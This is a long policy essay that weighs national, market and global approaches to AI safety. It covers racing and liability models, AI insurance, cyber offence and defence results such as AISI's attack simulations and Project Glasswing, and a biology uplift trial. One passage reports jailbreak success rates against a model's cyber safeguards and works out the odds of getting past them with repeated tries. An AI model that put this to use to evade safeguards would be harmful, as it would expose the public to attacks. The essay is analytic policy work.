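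Kratsios's argument is most convincing for harm that stays within one country. It is weaker for harm that crosses borders, because voters in Kenya have no say in how a Californian company tests its agents, whatever their parliament decides. American refusal makes a global framework unlikely but doesn't show that one would fail if the United States joined. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, argues that a treaty is unlikely because the US Senate would have to ratify it and nobody has the technology to check with confidence that China had paused. Harris still expects a deadly AI accident to push both presidents towards an emergency deal.

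### How regulation could make things worse

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments have bad incentives for regulating AI. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to care about it. They have strong reasons to compete militarily and to protect small, well-organized groups. For example, governments regulated nuclear technology strictly, yet they raced to build weapons while the civilian industry stagnated.

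The legislative process may also turn good intentions into laws that work against them. Tabarrok's example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, a triumph of the environmental movement that now obstructs clean energy. By his account, it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. He expects the same of AI safety laws, especially if they require permits.

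In the discussion below the essay on LessWrong, the user cousin_it asked why anyone would instead trust companies that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that the price of an asset reflects its future. A farmer about to retire doesn't ruin the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But a company's share price reflects only the damage that the company expects to pay for, which excludes harm to strangers unless the law makes the company liable.

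Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that supporters of regulation know how often it goes wrong but expect a world without it to be worse. He wanted specific rules, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do.

Tabarrok's argument applies to national regulation as much as to global regulation. If governments ignore harm beyond their borders, that is a reason for them to make an agreement. The better argument for national rules is that when one country adopts a bad rule, others can see the result and avoid it. If a bad rule is global, there is no country without it to compare with.

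Regulation may also concentrate power. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects both laissez-faire and the kind of licensing used for medicines. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that AI is too fundamental a technology to put under one licensing body, which would also face political pressure from the industry and its opponents. He proposes that private organizations verify developers' safety claims.

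If AI would save lives, delaying it would also mean more deaths. About 0.7% of people die each year, so Matthew Barnett, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, suggested that a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. This assumes that AI would prevent nearly every death as soon as it arrived, so a pause would probably lead to far fewer deaths than he estimated. Kokotajlo guessed that a well-timed one-year pause would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points.

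### When sanctions lower welfare

Game theory describes more precisely how safety rules can do harm. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which each developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed, s, but with probability p_r the unsafe developer has a disaster and loses everything it has won. The first to finish takes a large prize, and those who tie share it.

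When the race is short and the prize is large, these are nearly the only things that matter. The table shows each developer's return per unit of time if s = 1.5, with the return when both are safe set to 1:

| Chance of disaster, p_r | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe developer against a safe one | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Taking the risk pays, for each and for both |
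| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Each gains by cutting corners, but both end up worse off |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safety pays, for each and for both |

Two unsafe developers each get s(1 − p_r), so both are better off being safe if

p_r > 1 − 1/s

A developer choosing alone faces different odds. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize and gets 2s(1 − p_r). A safe developer gets 1 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If the rival is equally likely to be either, safety is the better choice only when 1 is greater than 3s(1 − p_r), which means

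p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, regulation helps between the thresholds of 33% and 78%, where developers would choose to be unsafe even though safety is better for both. Above 78%, they tend to choose safety anyway, and below 33%, forcing them to be safe makes them poorer.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues add sanctions. A safe developer can reduce an unsafe rival's speed by s_β, but doing so reduces its own speed by s_α. Between the two thresholds, this reduces unsafe behaviour. But if the chance of disaster is low, s_α is small and s_β is large, safe developers win races in which society would be better off if the fast ones won. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In the 20% example, a complete switch to safety would lower everyone's return from 1.2 to 1.

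Rewards, which speed up a safe rival, don't have this drawback. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and strong sanctions the better choice when the risk is clearly high. Small penalties have little effect in a short race, because an unsafe developer that gets caught loses only that round's earnings, which are trivial compared with the prize.

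The result depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average return of the developers in the race. Suppose that each disaster also costs outsiders h times what a safe developer would earn. Safety is then better overall when

p_r > (s − 1)/(s + h)

With s = 1.5 and h = 0, this gives the original 33%. With h = 100, the threshold drops to about 0.5%. The model is therefore a good argument against strict rules for systems that endanger mainly their makers, but a poor one when a system could harm millions of other people. Models in which one developer's failure ruins everyone better represent the catastrophes that advocates of global rules have in mind.

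### Making developers pay

Liability law exists to solve the problem of harm to outsiders. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers should pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, a standard called strict liability. Companies know more than regulators about which precautions work, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for better precautions.

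The main objection is that a company can't fully pay for damage that exceeds its own worth. If a firm worth $100 billion has a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the firm can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. According to an essay in Noema, once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets any larger.

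Weil would make companies pay damages for near misses, because nobody could collect the money after an actual catastrophe. In his example, an AI system runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the company would pay each victim an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

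Hanson proposes a formula instead of a jury's estimate. *Foom Liability*, named after the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself and escapes control, sets the damages at

D = (M + H) · F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and legislators would choose M and F. N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm, from a list of eight that includes intentional deception, negligent monitoring and theft. With the invented values M = $1 million, H = $9 million and F = 3, a company would owe $10 million if no warning signs contributed, $810 million if four did and about $66 billion if all eight did.

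Both schemes depend on near misses happening and being discovered. Weil admits that liability works badly if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do nothing to prevent large ones. US courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, though Weil thinks state courts or legislators could change that.

The schemes are the most ambitious substitute for a global framework, but they also would work best with an international agreement. Weil concedes that companies could move to places with weaker law, and says it would help a great deal to have a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforced each other's judgments. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he could see Hanson's plan helping if it "were enforced worldwide".

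### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance could make developers face the cost of an accident before it happens. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster would want to inspect the AI system first, and a developer that couldn't get cover couldn't release the system. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI. A LessWrong response to Hanson's *Foom Liability* suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories worldwide to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

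Nobody sells that much cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million, 1/200 of the lower figure. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurance company, says the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In the filing for its stock market launch, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

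Insurers are withdrawing from some smaller risks as well. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers pool losses that mostly happen independently, but one faulty model can injure thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*).

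Even small insurance policies can do some good, because insurers often run simulations to see how often a model makes mistakes before they cover it, which amounts to an outside audit. But a legal duty to hold $10 billion of cover would currently work much like a ban on frontier models. Some in the industry want the US government to act as a backstop. That would make cover easier to get, but taxpayers would carry the risk that liability law is meant to leave with the developer.

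### Evidence that outside pressure works

Lawsuits have changed how some companies behave. In November 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after families sued it over harm to teenagers and regulators raised concerns. Such cases involve an identifiable victim and a company that can pay. Customers are a weaker check, because they will pay for a system that works well for them but have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

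The clearest evidence is that a national government can stop a frontier developer within days, without a treaty. In June 2026 the US government shut down public access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading public model, because of security fears. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that officials used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball writes that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Ball also argues that Executive Order 14409 created a licensing system in practice, though the order expressly disclaims licensing.

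The episode also confirmed Ball's fears about licensing. It was unclear what a company had to do to get its model approved, and Ball thinks even the administration didn't know. In August, Leicht wrote in *Locked Down* that such interventions are often partly reversed but still leave information and power more concentrated in the state.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a more orderly kind of national rule, which would regulate large developers as companies once, for example, their annual spending on AI research passes a set level. A threshold based on training computation can miss a small but capable model, and companies may design models to stay just below it. Company-wide rules could also cover internal work, including the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. Since most frontier developers are American, one US law could reach most of them.

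Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, an AI bill could win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. A treaty would also need 67 Senate votes, plus a president willing to negotiate it and a foreign government willing to sign. A national law is therefore easier to achieve than a treaty, but a strong one is unlikely while Trump opposes it.

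### Using markets to reach across borders

National law applies only within a country's borders, but countries with large markets can influence companies elsewhere by setting conditions for access. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU states do this with their combined markets. The plan would not require agreement from Washington or Beijing. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), these countries would open their markets only to companies that accept testing before deployment and independent audits. They could also share test facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

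A developer would comply if the profit from the coalition's markets exceeded the cost of the tests and any delay elsewhere. The coalition would have to hold together, since a company could otherwise bargain with each member separately. Its members would also have to be willing to do without the best models, and critics think the plan fails on this point. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that middle powers can't match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology. When a domestic American decision closed Fable 5, allies lost access as a side effect, which suggests that they need the models more than Washington needs their business.

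In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht advises safety advocates in middle powers to pursue national interests instead of global governance. A policy adviser quoted in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". But the adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, because no member would have much influence alone.

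I think the plan could work for testing, because testing costs a developer far less than losing several large markets. It would do less to prevent dangers that arise before a product goes on sale, unless the audits also covered a company's internal work. The plan would be harder to apply to open-weight models, and Chinese ones already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to The Indian Express.

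### What the position has to show

The case for national rules and markets holds only if a global framework would add little to what countries and markets can do separately. This is plausible for ordinary accidents and fraud, because victims can sue, insurers can estimate the losses and governments can correct their rules afterwards.

Supporters of relying on national rules and markets would have to show that developers face the cost of a catastrophe before it happens, which liability and insurance don't yet ensure. They would also have to show that the United States and China will each adopt adequate rules and keep them even when the other seems to be progressing faster. The Fable case proves that the US government can stop a company, but not that it will do so when the country might lose its lead as a result.

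## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from stronger models

A model that can find flaws in software is as useful to engineers who repair them as to attackers who exploit them. The danger added by deliberate misuse therefore depends on which side gains more from each improvement. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that in several kinds of conflict, as both sides put in more resources, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later.

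### Attack first, defence later

One of their examples concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the program's developers and users don't know about. Attackers search for flaws to exploit, and defenders search for the same flaws to repair. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side searches at random. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. The expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

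S = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. The minimum signs are there because nobody can find more than N flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
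| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders search only a little for flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they discover. When both search a lot, defenders have already repaired most of what attackers find. A better search tool has the same effect as more searching, so better AI could help attackers while the tools are weak and help defenders once the tools are strong.

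This pattern occurs only if defenders can eventually cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the conditions. Software might, but the formula leaves out the new flaws that programmers add every day. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them. The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will probably find the same flaws more often, which helps the defender.

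The assumption that matters most in 2026 is that a defender who finds a flaw has also dealt with it. Suppose defenders repair only a share r of the flaws they find. If each side finds x flaws, the attacker can use

S = x · (1 − r · x / N)

The attacker's stock of usable flaws peaks when each side has found x = N / (2r) flaws, where N is the total number of flaws and r is the share of found flaws that defenders repair. The stock peaks before both sides have found every flaw only if r is more than one half. If defenders repair less than half of what they find, better tools keep adding to the attacker's stock until both sides have found everything. With ten flaws and r = 25%, the attacker ends up with 7.5 usable flaws, compared with none if defenders repair everything they find. A good outcome for defenders therefore depends on repair as much as on discovery.

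### How well models can attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

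By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before.

The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

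AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months (about a 2.8-fold increase per year), and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months (about 5.9-fold). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

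A separate study by Lyptus Research also found rapid growth in AI's offensive cyber capabilities, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

OpenAI sets a threshold for dangerous cyber capability, which it calls "Critical". On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

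OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model rated Critical if adequate safeguards are in place both during development and before deployment. A model rated High, the next level down, needs them only before deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company delayed some work on Astra while it strengthened its protections, then released the model widely on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber functions.

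The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, gave Astra and its predecessor 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by predicted difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

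Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with the strongest protection. This counts against a Critical rating, which concerns well-protected systems. But OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular and OpenAI may have used "hardened" for different levels of protection, and a threshold that depends on such a word leaves the developer a lot of discretion.

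Safeguards improved too, and by two crude measures they improved more than capability did. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, the share that succeeded fell almost fivefold, from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, while the number of challenges solved in Irregular's tests rose 2.5-fold. But attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once in ten tries. OpenAI makes repeated attempts harder by applying stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, though an attacker using another developer's model would not face those limits.

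### What defenders did with the same models

Anthropic (2026) gave defenders a head start on 7 April by launching Project Glasswing, which let organizations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in important software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a head start raises D before A. If each side finds four flaws out of ten, the attacker can use 2.4 of them on average. If the defender finds eight and the attacker still finds four, the attacker can use only 0.8.

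Defenders' head start is short. When Anthropic added about 150 partners in June, it warned that competitors could have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks.

In the first weeks, defenders at about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

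In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have installed fixes would put them at risk. It also accepts that publicly available models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. AISI's simulation instead measures the ability to complete an attack, and Mythos Preview did clearly better on it than Opus 4.6.

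Repair has been much slower than discovery, at least for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to these projects. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November ones from Anthropic (2026):

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
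|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch, or repair, doubled, but the backlog tripled. A much longer list contained 37,966 possible flaws, and outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The 12% repair rate is far below the one half that defenders need in the extended formula. The rate may well rise, since many of the reports are recent and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it.

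The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that high. False alarms still help attackers indirectly by using up maintainers' time.

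Even the number of repairs is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and Anthropic sells tools for finding them, so both have a financial interest in the matter.

In May, serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found took two weeks on average to patch. That average can't include flaws that nobody had patched yet, so the typical wait is longer. Even after a patch is released, an attacker can still exploit the flaw until users install it. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details. Anthropic plans to shorten this to 30 days for serious flaws, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security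 Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may speed up repairs, but it will also expose the users of any project that misses it. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Anthropic's commercial security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using an ordinary public model. Anthropic said in November that it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The issues may be less serious than those in the open-source count, but the contrast suggests that open-source projects are short of people paid to make repairs.

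### Evidence from real attacks

If stronger models mainly helped attackers, successful attacks should eventually become more common. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all entries published in 2026. It knew of attackers exploiting only two of those flaws.

Garrity sees the small number of exploited flaws as a sign that the project has fallen short of its publicity. It could also mean that the project succeeded, because a flaw that defenders repair in time is useless to an attacker. It is also possible that attackers would never have found most of these flaws, in which case repairing them prevented little. The security researcher Eric Rescorla made that argument in 2005 about people who search for flaws, and the formula gives the same result as long as both sides find only a small share of the flaws.

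The count also leaves out flaws that attackers found themselves. Google has confirmed the first case of real attackers using an AI-developed zero-day exploit, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. On the defending side, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. These cases show that both uses happen, but not which is more common.

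None of these figures measures total losses, so they don't show whether cybercrime cost more in 2026 than in 2025. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to AI, since losses also depend on how many criminals are active and how much business moves online. Comparing similar organizations with and without AI-assisted defences would provide better evidence. So far, there is strong evidence that models have become better at attacking, but little about how much more harm attackers do with them.

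### What the biology trial found

For biological weapons, the main worry is that a chatbot could replace years of laboratory training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with the kind of randomised trial that Luca Righetti, a co-author, had called for. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading language models, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

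The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that AI made people worse. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between.

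The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, a small benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and a fivefold increase is very unlikely.

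AI did help people get further. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions but often gave wrong answers when a task required exact genetic sequences. In the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

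Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back. But the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a criminal would have to obtain, and the participants practised separate tasks without having to combine them.

Developers had become cautious before these results came out. In June 2025, the month the trial began, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards because its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups but had not crossed CB-2.

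That judgment doesn't contradict the trial, because a well-resourced group can hire trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more from a model because they notice its errors and know what to ask next. AI may therefore make existing specialists more dangerous before it creates many new ones. In Bostrom's terms, the number of people capable of an attack would stay about the same at first, but the worst that some of them could do would increase, and a trial with novices can't detect that increase.

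### Why software and biology may differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI can shift the balance between attack and defence either way, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. One reason is that defences take longer to deploy in biology than in software. A company can repair its own website within hours, and even a volunteer can often patch a program within weeks. A new vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed, and the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to win approval. A better model can shorten the design stage but speeds up these later stages less.

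Having the better model may not be enough for defenders either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still can't easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. If attack is fundamentally easier than defence in some field, giving defenders the best models first won't solve the problem. The controls on dangerous materials that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could still help, since they don't depend on inventing a cure.

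*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the defender's later advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that organizations invest in defence. Large technology companies do, because they lose money when their products fail. But a small hospital may run old software for years because it can't afford to replace it, and open-source volunteers receive little or nothing from the companies that depend on their work. As models improve, the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organizations could widen, so that average losses fall while the worst-defended organizations lose more. Pandemic preparation has the same problem on a larger scale, because everyone benefits whether or not they help pay for it.

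It also matters whether an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, and attackers make 100. If each attempt is a small fraud, the defence prevents about 99% of the losses. If each attempt is the release of a contagious pathogen and a single release can start a pandemic, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Most cybercrime resembles the fraud case, but an attack that shuts down a national power grid would be closer to the pathogen case.

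*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than asking which side it favours. A government or a company can do some of this work without an international agreement, such as paying open-source maintainers, replacing a hospital's old software or stockpiling protective equipment. However, a head start for defenders lasts only until another developer, in any country, releases a comparable model without adequate safeguards.

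## Whether competition erodes safety when no common rule binds developers

Bengio's coordination problem arises even in a small decision, such as whether to test a model for another month. The developer bears all the losses from the delay, because a rival may take its customers and its lead, but it considers only its own share of the danger that the delay removes. A common rule that limits all competing developers at once would remove the fear of falling behind.

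Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this argument formally in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses once how much safety to give up for speed, and teams have an incentive to be careless because finishing first is valuable. In Han and colleagues' models of over-regulation, only the careless developer loses its winnings in a disaster. But when the danger is shared, a careful developer can lose everything through a rival's mistake.

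### When cheaper computing makes AI more dangerous

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing used for performance and for safety. The first formula gives the system's performance, p. The second gives s, the odds that the developer causes no disaster. A and B stand for productivity, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The most important number, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it performs better. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, but a disaster caused by any developer cancels the prize and leaves every developer with a loss.

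If computing gets cheaper and every developer buys four times as much for both purposes, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds improve by 41% if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 29% if θ is 1.5. Cheaper computing makes AI more dangerous when θ exceeds α/β, which is a precise version of the claim that risk rises with capability. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose their spending freely, but they assume values for θ and don't measure it.

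Their model also implies that keeping a careful company near the front does not always help. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to concentrate on safety. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes things worse.

### How much a common rule would slow the race

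The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI system able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At each moment the hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

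| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet |
| F | Capability, from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end |
| h(F) | Danger per month of having models with capability F |
| dF/dt | Speed at which capability rises |
| k(F) | Danger of each further unit of capability, from training a model whose properties nobody knows yet |
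| S | Stock of safety knowledge |

The two terms in brackets correspond to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state risk and transition risk. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the main scenario, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts all later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore exposes people to each level of capability for longer, but developers know more about safety when they reach each level.

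Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan calls the reduction in H from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. Whether developers accept the delay depends on who decides:

- Under a common rule, they accept it if V ≥ r.
- In a race, each accepts it only if V ≥ N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value the profits lose by arriving a month later, and N is the number of developers. The symbol κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

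Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, which means that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Under a common rule, all developers arrive together, so a month's delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, and each developer loses only the 0.25%. A racing developer that waits a month loses another 2.5% because its chance of winning falls. It also counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. It therefore waits only if the month reduces cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction required under a common rule.

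In the main scenario, the racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 6%. Less complete remedies fall in between:

| Change to the race | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One developer adopts the common rule's pace by itself | 0.06%, its rivals 35% | 57% |
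| Every developer spends 25% of its computing on safety, up from 5% | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule that may delay the end by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

One careful developer achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partway. Extra safety spending helps less than expected because developers race harder when the danger falls. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't limit speed, so Gan concludes that its audits could reduce risk but would not stop the race.

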